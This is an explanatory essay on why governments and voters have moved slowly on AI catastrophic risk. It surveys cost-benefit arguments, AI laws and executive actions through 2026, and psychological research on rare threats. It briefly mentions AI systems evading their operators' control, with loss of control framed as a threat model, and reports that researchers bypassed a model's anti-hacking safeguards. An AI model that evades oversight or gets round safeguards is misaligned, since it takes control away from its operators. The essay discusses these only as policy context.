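# Why governments and publics have been slow to act on AI risk: signalling, salience and the evidence from other catastrophic threats

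## What governments could do about AI risk, and what they had done by December 2026

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI systems, or people using them, will kill or gravely harm a large share of a country's or the world's people. Existential risk is the narrower risk that they will end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. People who worry about either usually have in mind large attacks on computer systems, new biological weapons, or loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Governments have known of these warnings since at least 2023. They have passed some laws, most of them recent, and have left a good deal to the companies' own promises. The reasons they have moved slowly are disputed, and the proposed explanations range from how people think about rare threats to the view that waiting was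 sensible.

Expected loss is the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million lives is an expected loss of a thousand lives. Concern is how worried people say they are when asked about an issue, whereas salience is how much they think about it unprompted and how much it affects their political choices. A voter may be very concerned about AI but never consider it when voting, so high concern alone gives politicians little reason to act.

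### The measures that advocates call cheap

Most proposals aim at frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable AI models. These five recur most often:

- Outside testing before release. A government laboratory or an independent firm gets access to a new model and tries, for example, to make it help with a cyberattack or evade its operators' control.
- Incident reporting. The developer must tell an authority when a model does something dangerous, much as airlines report near misses.
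- Whistleblower protection. The employer may not punish staff who report a danger.
- Published safety plans, which the laws call frameworks. The developer states which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.
- Mandatory screening of DNA orders. Firms that make synthetic DNA compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the buyer is, so that somebody with a recipe from an AI model cannot simply order the ingredients.

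The people who call such steps obvious are mostly AI safety researchers and campaigners, and their standard example is DNA screening. Buck Shlegeris, head of the research organisation Redwood Research, has similarly said that there are about forty known precautions AI companies could take internally, that none seems very hard, and that together they would probably remove much of the danger from models with aims of their own. Shlegeris doubts that companies have the time or willingness to take many of them.

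Few who make the claim estimate the total cost. They point instead to existing practice: large DNA makers voluntarily screen orders, free screening software exists, and large AI developers already publish safety plans. The state laws described below also exempt smaller developers from their main duties, which apply only to those with revenue above 500 million dollars a year. If compliance took 20 million dollars of staff time (an illustrative figure, probably high for writing plans and filing reports), it would cost a firm at that threshold 4 percent of its annual revenue, and the leading developers a far smaller share.

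Outside testing is different because its main drawback is delay. In May 2026 the White House drafted an order on government review of new models that allowed the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials pushed for 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. Their push for a shorter review suggests that the delay matters to companies. Whether the measures are still a small burden after counting delay and lost benefits is a question for the critics who defend waiting.

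### What a small cut in risk is worth

Whether a measure is cheap depends on its benefit as well as its cost, and advocates think the benefit is enormous. They use the value of a statistical life, which US agencies already apply to road safety and clean air. Economists infer this value largely from the extra pay that people accept for dangerous work. If 10,000 workers each accept an additional one-in-10,000 chance of death for an extra 1,000 dollars a year, together they receive 10 million dollars for one expected death, which is close to the value the agencies use.

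Now suppose that some set of rules lowers the chance of an event that would kill everybody in the United States by 0.01 percentage points, which is again one in 10,000. With 340 million people:

340,000,000 × 0.0001 = 34,000 expected lives

34,000 × 10 million dollars = 340 billion dollars

Put another way, each resident would pay 1,000 dollars, once, for the kind of small reduction in personal risk that the 10 million dollar figure was designed to value. By the same arithmetic, a programme that costs 1 billion dollars pays for itself if it lowers the chance of the catastrophe by about one in 3.4 million.

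The result is only as reliable as the assumed cut in risk, and nobody has measured how much a published safety plan or a reporting duty lowers the chance of catastrophe. A plan that a company publishes and then ignores does not lower it at all. By this calculation, even a very small cut in risk would justify a measure, but which measures would achieve one remains an open question.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley developed the argument more fully in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They considered a package of US programmes against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, costing less than 400 billion dollars over a decade, and judged that it would reduce the risk of catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. For a population of 340 million, that means saving 340,000 expected lives at under 1.2 million dollars each, roughly a tenth of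 what US agencies will pay to save a life elsewhere. Shulman and Thornley count only people now alive, and argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending far more than governments do. They reject the usual argument from longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most, as a basis for policy because it would justify almost any sacrifice today, which they argue no democratic electorate would accept. The weakest part of their case is the estimate of 0.1 percentage points, because it is their own judgment and not a measurement.

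The economist Charles Jones reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). Jones starts from what Americans have already been willing to pay to reduce the risk of death. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the country in effect gave up about 4 percent of a year's output to reduce a risk of death of about 0.3 percent. If a life is valued at 10 million dollars, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars per person, more than a year's output per head. Jones then builds a model in which spending lowers the risk at a diminishing rate, and concludes that spending at least 1 percent of output a year, about 300 billion dollars, can be justified even with no weight on future generations. The result depends heavily on how effective the spending is, and the best amount to spend falls towards zero where spending barely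 lowers the risk.

Neither work estimates what the five measures would cost. But both defend spending far more than incident reports or whistleblower rules would plausibly cost, so the cheapest measures would still look worthwhile even if the estimates of risk and effectiveness were wrong by a factor of a hundred.

### Laws in the states and in Europe

California was the first American state to act. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and they may not retaliate against whistleblowers. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than the literature on this subject uses. It does not require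 developers to let outsiders test their models. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California carries out the law will matter well beyond the state. This seems right, since for most of 2026 no other state had a comparable law in force.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (The Paypers 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Developers with more than 500 million dollars in yearly revenue will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach 1 million dollars, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the threshold. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but the audits start only in 2028. Auditing how a company runs its safety work is also different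 from testing a model before its public release.

California may add more measures. In November 2026 it unveiled proposals, not yet adopted, for emergency shutdowns and for independent monitors in the laboratories. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the proposals as sweeping.

The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Its AI Act has placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and those with the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block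 market access, and fine providers 3%...*). For a company with 50 billion euros in turnover, the maximum fine is 1.5 billion euros, far larger than New York's.

A week earlier, on 27 July, the Union had loosened another part of the same law. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect that day and postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The first of these duties had been due in August 2026. The postponed rules concern particular uses of AI more than catastrophe, so the delay has less bearing on catastrophic risk than its critics sometimes suggest.

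### Which US federal steps bind a company

The main federal text on testing before release is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It requires federal agencies to strengthen their own networks, form a clearinghouse for software flaws and, within 60 days, design a "voluntary framework" for reviewing models. It requires nothing of developers, but those that take part in the framework can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Section 3(c) rules out reading the section as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

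The review is narrow as well as voluntary. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on a classified assessment of their cyber capabilities. The review would therefore not cover a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking.

Even this was a marked change for an administration that had favoured leaving the industry alone (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Officials finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). They had still not published it on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Dahlkamp,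 Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in August, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that the plan exempted lower-cost "open" models, which anyone can download and run. Because the text was secret, outsiders could not check how strict the tests were or what would happen if a model did badly.

The US government did compel a developer once, but through export controls. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, including access by foreign citizens on Anthropic's staff. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces the letter to reports that researchers had found a way round the models' safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice,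 so it switched the models off for everybody. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners for one of the models, and on 30 June, 18 days after the letter, it wrote that a licence was "no longer required", as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

The letter's legal basis is uncertain. The department relied on its power to control emerging technologies and on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds unprecedented, and notes that the department had long held that remote access to software is not an export. An Anthropic customer sued to have the directive struck down. The letter named only one company and did not lead to a general rule, so it placed no duties on other developers.

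They may still have drawn a lesson. On 26 June another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. In July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed whether the review was truly voluntary as an open question. By December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) could describe a bill to license models as, in effect, putting the administration's existing approach into law. That may describe the practice fairly, but the practice has no basis in the order, which disclaims exactly this power. It depends on companies fearing another letter, so it can end whenever the officials in charge lose interest.

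The federal plan for audits also relies on companies' promises. On 29 September six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent of xAI) signed an accord with the White House that Trump called "morally binding". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Deadlines followed in December. By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place and to "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the commitments remain voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish.

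Federal incident reporting is at an earlier stage. The White House task force on AI is called the Super Intelligence Force, in keeping with an instruction to agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). At a meeting in October, the force told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), though there was not yet a settled channel for doing so. At the same meeting, it gave Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, the job of setting one up (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

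Of the five measures, DNA screening has perhaps the oddest history. In a 2024 framework, the White House asked scientists with federal grants to buy synthetic DNA only from firms that screen orders. A May 2025 order gave officials 90 days to revise the framework, and two months later the administration's AI Action Plan called for making screening a condition of federal funding. In mid-2026 there was still no general legal requirement to screen. Party conflict and AI developers' lobbying do not easily explain the lack of a requirement, because screening is inexpensive and administrations of both parties have favoured it.

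### The bills in Congress

Congress had passed none of the main frontier safety bills by early December 2026. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, began as part of a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four cosponsors on 23 July, about seven weeks after the draft. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls that fast for Congress on any subject. The bill would have required public safety frameworks and, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, independent audits. It would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, which lost it support among safety advocates and some Democrats.

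By mid-September other members of Congress had proposed a testing programme in the Energy Department, a compulsory "kill switch" and an outright ban on superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no bill with enough support to advance. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill with a duty of care for developers, a federal power to block unsafe models and another override of state laws.

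The three proposals under consideration in December are stronger. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws. They differ in who does the testing and in what a developer needs before releasing a model.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, as revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy (House, both parties) | Schiff (Senate, Democrat) | Trahan (House, Democrat) |
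| Who tests models | Government evaluators placed inside companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| What release requires | Meeting safety standards set by government | Approval in advance | No binding federal safety standard |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also regulate AI development itself. It would allow the government's AI testing centre to limit how fast a developer's models gain in capability, and so to forbid fully automated AI research. Hashim and colleagues rate it the strongest of the three but think its biggest problem is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately, but most other provisions would start 18 months after the Act passed. If Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, they would apply from July 2028. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January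 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again.

### Britain, China and the summits

Britain has tested frontier models since 2023 through a government body now called the AI Security Institute. The institute is well regarded technically, but its access to models has depended largely on the developers' agreement. In July 2024 the government promised to place legal requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but it had introduced no bill by the end of 2025.

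China does have binding rules that apply before release. Since 2023, providers of public chatbots and similar services that could sway opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The assessment deals largely with political content and social order. A 2025 official safety framework lists loss of human control as a danger, but it is only guidance. China's example shows that a state can make companies wait for permission when it wants to, and that what it checks for depends on what it fears most.

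International AI summits have moved away from safety, which was the focus of the first one, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a later turn towards sovereignty, investment and the adoption of AI. It also finds a growing consensus among lawmakers that developers should be required to adopt and publish safety frameworks. This is among the cheapest measures on the list and the least demanding for companies, several of which were publishing such documents before any law required it.

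### What needs explaining

Governments have acted on AI risk, increasingly so through the second half of 2026, but they acted late and many of their measures were only requests. OpenAI publicly called for licensing of powerful models around the time of the first summit, yet at the end of 2026 licensing was still one senator's bill. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, supported by Elon Musk, said the industry should slow down, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found that senators of both parties expected nothing to pass. No US federal statute requires developers to let outsiders test a model before release. The first compulsory state audits are more than a year away, and DNA screening, which hardly anyone opposes in principle, has been delayed longest. If the expected losses are anywhere near as large as the calculations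 above imply, governments should have adopted measures at this cost early and attached penalties to them.

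## The view that people do not feel a rare and unprecedented threat

The case for cheap precautions rests on multiplying a small probability by an enormous loss, but few people judge danger that way. They go by what they remember and can picture, and nobody remembers an AI catastrophe. Some psychologists and legal scholars think this is a large part of why governments neglect such risks. Voters, and often officials, may agree that a disaster is possible without fearing it, so they do not press for precautions.

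### Wiener's tragedy of the uncommons

The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener sets out this view most fully in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016). The title plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which many people share a resource such as a fishery and each takes a little too much, until the stock collapses. Societies often avoid that outcome because they get a warning. Catches shrink, prices rise, and people who have seen one fishery fail agree on quotas for the next. In a 2005 review of Richard Posner's book *Catastrophe*, Wiener had already contrasted this with rare catastrophes such as an asteroid or an engineered plague, which may strike with no gradual worsening beforehand and no time to respond. He considers this inability to learn from experience, more than uncertainty itself, the best argument for acting in advance.

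One reason people do not feel a rare and unprecedented threat is that they judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the availability heuristic. Yudkowsky (2008), a writer on AI risk, repeats their best-known example, in which most people wrongly guess that more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter, because it is easier to search for words by their first letter. An event that has never happened supplies no examples, so it seems more unreal than rare. Wiener calls this the unavailability heuristic.

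The same habit makes people exaggerate some rare dangers. Yudkowsky cites a 1978 study in which Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how many deaths various causes produce, and found that people greatly overestimated the deaths from rare causes. The causes in that study included tornadoes and botulism, which occasionally kill people and make the news when they do, whereas a catastrophe that has never happened gets no such coverage.

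Wiener's next mechanism is mass numbing, the failure of people's feelings to grow with the number of victims. In a 1997 experiment, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a grant of 10 million dollars. When the disease threatened 15,000 people, the median answer was 9,000 lives, and when it threatened 290,000, the median was 100,000. People required the same grant to save eleven times as many lives because more people were at risk. Ten years later, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic gave people five dollars for filling in a survey and then asked them to donate to a hunger charity. Those who read about one named girl gave 2.38 dollars on average, and those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave 1.14. Those who read both gave 1.43, so the statistics seem to have weakened their sympathy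 for the girl.

*Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (Arithmetic of Compassion, 2019) applies this work to human extinction. It draws on the writer Bryan Walsh, who says that people "privilege emotional memories over hard numbers". People have no memories of human extinction, so they have only numbers to judge the risk by.

Wiener's remaining mechanism, underdeterrence, is more legal than psychological. Courts discourage carelessness by making whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards. Suppose a company worth 10 billion dollars runs a 1 percent chance of causing 1 trillion dollars in damage. The expected loss to society is 10 billion dollars. The company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only 100 million, and it would refuse to spend 200 million to remove the danger. After a global catastrophe, there might also be no court to sue in and no company left to pay.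 Nobody in this example misjudges anything, so underdeterrence is the hardest of Wiener's mechanisms to correct with better information.

For these reasons, Wiener expects experts to worry more than the public about rare and unprecedented catastrophes. This would reverse the familiar pattern, in which experts usually complain that the public worries too much about dangers in the news.

### Paying to save birds

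The best-known evidence that people neglect scale comes from research Exxon commissioned after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in 1989. The company expected the authorities to put a price on the damage by asking people what unspoiled nature was worth to them, and it wanted to test such surveys. For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) collected questionnaires from 1,205 adults at two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta. Respondents read about a rule that would put covers over ponds of waste oil, where migrating waterfowl land and die, and stated the most they would pay for it. Three groups were told that the covers would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. Their average answers were 80, 78 and 88 dollars respectively, and the median was 25 dollars in every group.

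In a parallel survey of 1,607 people about oil spills, respondents likewise offered no more for a programme against all spills than for one against small spills only. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. Kahneman later argued that people picture a single bird soaked in oil and offer an amount that depends on how the picture makes them feel.

Economists who relied on such surveys objected strongly. One of them, Carson, had led the survey for the state of Alaska after the spill, so each side had an interest in the answer. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, Carson (1997) points out that the questionnaire also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, so respondents who went by the percentages had little reason to value the programmes differently. A few very large answers also distorted the averages.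 Carson lists more than 30 surveys in which people were willing to pay more for more of the good, and attributes most of the exceptions to small samples, hurried interviews and poor descriptions.

That shows that people do not always ignore scale, but they may respond to it only weakly. Carson's reanalysis of the bird survey, with the extreme answers trimmed, implies a payment of about 48 dollars for the smallest programme and 64 for the largest, so a hundredfold increase in birds raised the payment by about a third. Carson says the usual test shows only whether people pay more, not whether they pay enough more. Somebody could pass it and still value preventing a million deaths at little more than preventing a thousand. Economic theory does not require payments to rise in proportion, since people have limited budgets and may care less about each additional bird, but the calculations in favour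 of AI precautions count every life equally.

### Small chances, ignored or exaggerated

Probability raises a puzzle of its own, because the leading theory of how people treat small chances predicts too much worry about them. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people who choose between gambles replace the stated probability *p* with a decision weight *w(p)*:

w(p) = p^δ / [p^δ + (1 − p)^δ]^(1/δ)

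If δ were 1, the weight would equal the probability. Tversky and Kahneman estimated δ at 0.69 for losses. For a 1 percent chance of a loss:

0.01^0.69 = 0.0417 and 0.99^0.69 = 0.9931

w(0.01) = 0.0417 / (0.0417 + 0.9931)^1.449 = 0.0417 / 1.051 ≈ 0.04

People treat a stated 1 percent chance roughly as they should treat a 4 percent chance. By the same formula, they treat a chance of one in a thousand as about 0.8 percent, eight times its actual size. Voters who thought like this would demand more protection against catastrophe than the expected loss justifies. Yet people tend to buy too little insurance against unlikely disasters. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI, describes this finding as widely accepted in behavioural economics.

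Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found much of the answer in 2004. They asked 100 students to choose between gambles. Half read the odds in writing, as in most earlier experiments. The others saw two unmarked buttons on a screen and could press them as often as they liked to learn the odds before making one choice that counted. In one problem, one option was a certain loss of 3 points and the other was a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The certain loss was chosen by 64 percent of the students who read the odds but only 28 percent of those who learned by pressing, and the rest risked the larger loss.

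The students who sampled stopped early, after a median of 15 presses, or seven or eight per button. A one-in-ten loss has a 48 percent chance (0.9^7) of never appearing in seven draws, so about half of them would never have seen it. The same person can give a rare loss too much weight when the odds are written down, because written odds draw attention to it, and too little when relying on experience, because they have usually not met the loss, or not lately.

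Experience with AI is mostly reassuring, but it is weak evidence of safety. Somebody who has used a chatbot daily for three years has had about a thousand days without a catastrophe, and may naturally conclude that AI is safe. Yet even if the chance of catastrophe were 1 percent a year, the chance of ten years without one would be 0.99^10, or about 90 percent. Researchers do publish odds of an AI catastrophe, and Tversky and Kahneman's formula suggests that people who read and believe those odds should be more alarmed than the odds warrant. But most people do not read them, and the published odds vary so widely that it is hard to know which to believe.

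Stated odds do not alarm everyone, either. In 1993 Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey gave people money in a laboratory, exposed it to a known chance of loss, and let them bid for insurance. When the chance of loss was 1 percent, some people bid nothing and others bid several times the expected loss. For a 40-dollar loss, the expected loss would be 40 cents. At higher probabilities the bids came much closer to the expected loss. The usual explanation is that people dismiss a chance below some threshold and overreact to one above it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites research suggesting that people who worry easily have a lower threshold and buy more insurance. If the pattern holds for AI, a small group would be very alarmed and a larger group would see no reason for alarm, with few people in between. AI risk is very different from a small loss in a laboratory,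 but the pattern fits the way the two camps misunderstand each other.

### How people judge extinction

Advocates who worry about extinction may also have a different kind of loss in mind from most people. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills nearly everybody and a war that kills everybody. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only extinction ends humanity's future, though he expected most people to disagree.

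Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, first on 1,251 people in Britain and then on 855 in the United States. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said which step was worse, from no deaths to 80 percent or from 80 to 100 percent. Separate groups saw altered versions of the question. The table shows the share who thought the step to extinction was worse.

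| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile and nobody dies | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity, if it survives, reaches a far better world | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues used the zebras and the sterility to weaken sympathy for the immediate victims. With less sympathy, more people thought about the future of the species, though in the American sample the effect of sterility was too small to rule out chance. The researchers also asked the plain question of a small group, recruited through the effective altruism movement, who named existential risk as the most important cause. Of the 28 who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, 24 thought the step to extinction was the worse one.

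Schubert and colleagues suggest this could partly explain why societies spend so little on preventing extinction. It better explains why campaigners and the public talk differently about extinction. A voter who sees the death of everybody as only somewhat worse than the death of 80 percent still has good reason to want to prevent both, and the calculations by Shulman and Thornley and by Jones don't count future generations anyway. In a separate American sample of 183 people, 78 percent called extinction bad, and participants on average rated preventing it as more important to fund than other areas of government, such as education and health care.

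People give preventing human extinction a lower priority when they have to rank it against other issues. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that 63 percent of their American respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's "very highest priority". But when another American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

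The respondents did not think extinction especially unlikely. The median American put the chance at 5 percent within a century and the median Chinese respondent at 15 percent, while the median in a survey of 80 specialists was 6 percent. These figures count against Wiener's claim that experts worry more than the public, if worrying more means giving a higher estimate. They may not be robust, since in an older survey only 3 percent of people expected extinction within 100 years. Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be before it became the top priority. The median answers were 30 percent in the United States and 40 percent in China, well above the chances respondents gave.

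The researchers then tried to change people's minds. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half were first asked how likely a danger that would kill everybody in a city of one million would have to be to become the top priority. When asked the same about human extinction, their median answer was 9.5 percent, against 20 percent among those who had not considered the city. People can respond to scale when they compare two sizes directly, but this half gave extinction no higher priority over health care, education and other issues than the other half did. In another experiment, with 568 people, some took a lesson of 10 to 15 minutes on multiplying the probability of a harm by its size. Most learned the method, but it did not change their priorities, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 percent, against 12 percent among people who had not had the lesson.

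If people neglected extinction only because they misjudged the odds or overlooked the number of deaths, these corrections should have changed their minds. The results fit better with the idea that people's beliefs about extinction have little emotional force. They also fit explanations that involve no bias. Coleman and colleagues note that people may care more about those who are suffering now, or may doubt that anyone can identify measures that work, although 92 percent of one American sample thought some action could reduce the risk at least slightly.

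### Worry and attention during COVID-19

Another version of the psychological view holds that people can only worry so much, so when they become more afraid of one thing, they become less afraid of others. The psychologist Elke Weber proposed this "finite pool of worry" in the 1990s to explain why concern for the environment rises and falls. If this is right, people would worry less about AI when they worry more about wars, prices or disease. The COVID-19 pandemic provided an unusually good test because it created a large new fear almost everywhere within a few months.

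*Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports surveys of the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and in June 2020, during lockdown. Three of the four measures of how serious people thought climate change was showed no significant change, and the fourth fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55 percent chose climate change and 33 percent COVID-19. Discussion of climate change fell much more, with the share of British tweets that mentioned "climate" dropping from 0.145 percent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 percent in its first six months. Whitmarsh had earlier reported that the 2008 recession did displace concern about climate change, so the team was not hostile to the hypothesis that a new worry can displace an old one.

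In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), Sisco, Constantino, Weber and colleagues tracked surveys, news and Twitter in the United States, Italy and China. As worry about COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. An earlier version, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), drew on about 20,000 survey responses and 17.6 million tweets, and found that people who became more worried about the virus tended to become more worried about the climate too. However, *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* (2025), a review of research on young people, calls the evidence mixed.

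The evidence therefore better supports the idea of a finite pool of attention, in which a new threat can make an old one less salient without reducing concern about it. It is harder to say whether worry about AI is as durable as worry about the climate. Evensen and colleagues think that, after years of familiarity, climate change may have become a permanent worry for many people in Britain. Fear of AI is newer, and a war or a recession might displace it more easily.

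### The trouble with agencies

All this evidence concerns individuals, but governments long ago handed many decisions about risk to agencies whose staff do not have to rely on their feelings. The US Environmental Protection Agency regulates chemicals that might cause one extra cancer among a million people, a risk too small for any voter to feel. Its analysts have data, procedures and a dollar value for a life. Posner recommended the same cost-benefit analysis for catastrophes because it cuts through psychological and political confusion. He cautiously valued a life at only $50,000, on the premise that people will pay almost nothing to avoid very unlikely events. US agencies were using about $7 million. Even so, he put the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion, and serious precautions passed the test. If faulty intuition were the whole problem, agencies with this tool should have corrected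 it years ago.

Defenders of the psychological view answer that officials and scientists are prone to the same biases as everyone else. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) argues that agencies misjudge catastrophic risks because of self-interest as well as bias, and that presidents and legislators are unlikely to correct them. Voters feel falsely safe from dangers they have never experienced, and a politician who ignores an exotic risk will probably never be held accountable.

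Even experts can see a risk as small when it is not. Around 2000, scientists tried to put an upper limit on the chance that a new particle collider would destroy the Earth, and one group arrived at 2 in 100 million. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* points out that this sounds negligible, since it is about an American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack. But the disaster would have killed all six billion people then alive, so the limit allowed for as many as 120 expected deaths, and few people would approve an experiment that was certain to kill even one.

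Specialists can be numb too, but in the collider case they believed there was almost nothing to fear. The officials responsible for DNA screening had no such belief, since administrations of both parties had favoured screening. Numbness and unavailability may explain why hardly any voters noticed the delay, but not why officials who had already recognised the threat and had a cheap remedy left it unfinished.

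## The view that voters and politicians discount the future

Many economists and political scientists think democracies put off protection against disasters partly because people discount the future, giving less weight to something because it comes later. On this view, voters and politicians may understand what AI could do but still delay precautions, because the harm seems some way off and the cost falls now. Officials who recognise a danger may therefore prefer to leave it to their successors.

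### The arithmetic of waiting

The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which somebody marks down a future cost or benefit. At a constant rate *r*, a loss *L* that will come in *t* years has this value today:

present value = L / (1 + r)^t

For a loss of 1 trillion dollars, the formula gives these present values, in billions of dollars:

| Discount rate | Loss in 5 years | Loss in 24 years | Loss in 50 years |
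|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 906 | 622 | 372 |
| 7% | 713 | 197 | 34 |

A discount rate of 7 percent a year reduces the present value of a loss by almost 97 percent if the loss is 50 years away, but by less than a third if it is 5 years away. Discounting can therefore explain neglect of a distant catastrophe much better than neglect of a near one.

A government that uses such a rate is not necessarily impatient. Hardisty and Weber (2009), in *Discounting future green*, distinguish the rate that officials should use to compare costs and benefits from the rates implicit in people's own decisions. Economists generally base the official rate on the return from a cautious investment. At 7 percent, 34 billion dollars grows to 1 trillion in 50 years, so a government that spends more than 34 billion today to prevent a 1 trillion dollar loss in 50 years could have done better by investing the money. Somebody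 who takes 100 dollars now over 120 next year has a personal rate of at least 20 percent. Personal rates help predict how people will vote but do not settle what their government ought to do.

The investment argument works much less well for lives than for money, because it leads to conclusions few people would accept. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, points out in the Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026) that at a discount rate of 5 percent a year, one person alive today would count for more than 8 billion people 500 years from now. By the same reasoning, Christopher Columbus would count for more than everyone now living.

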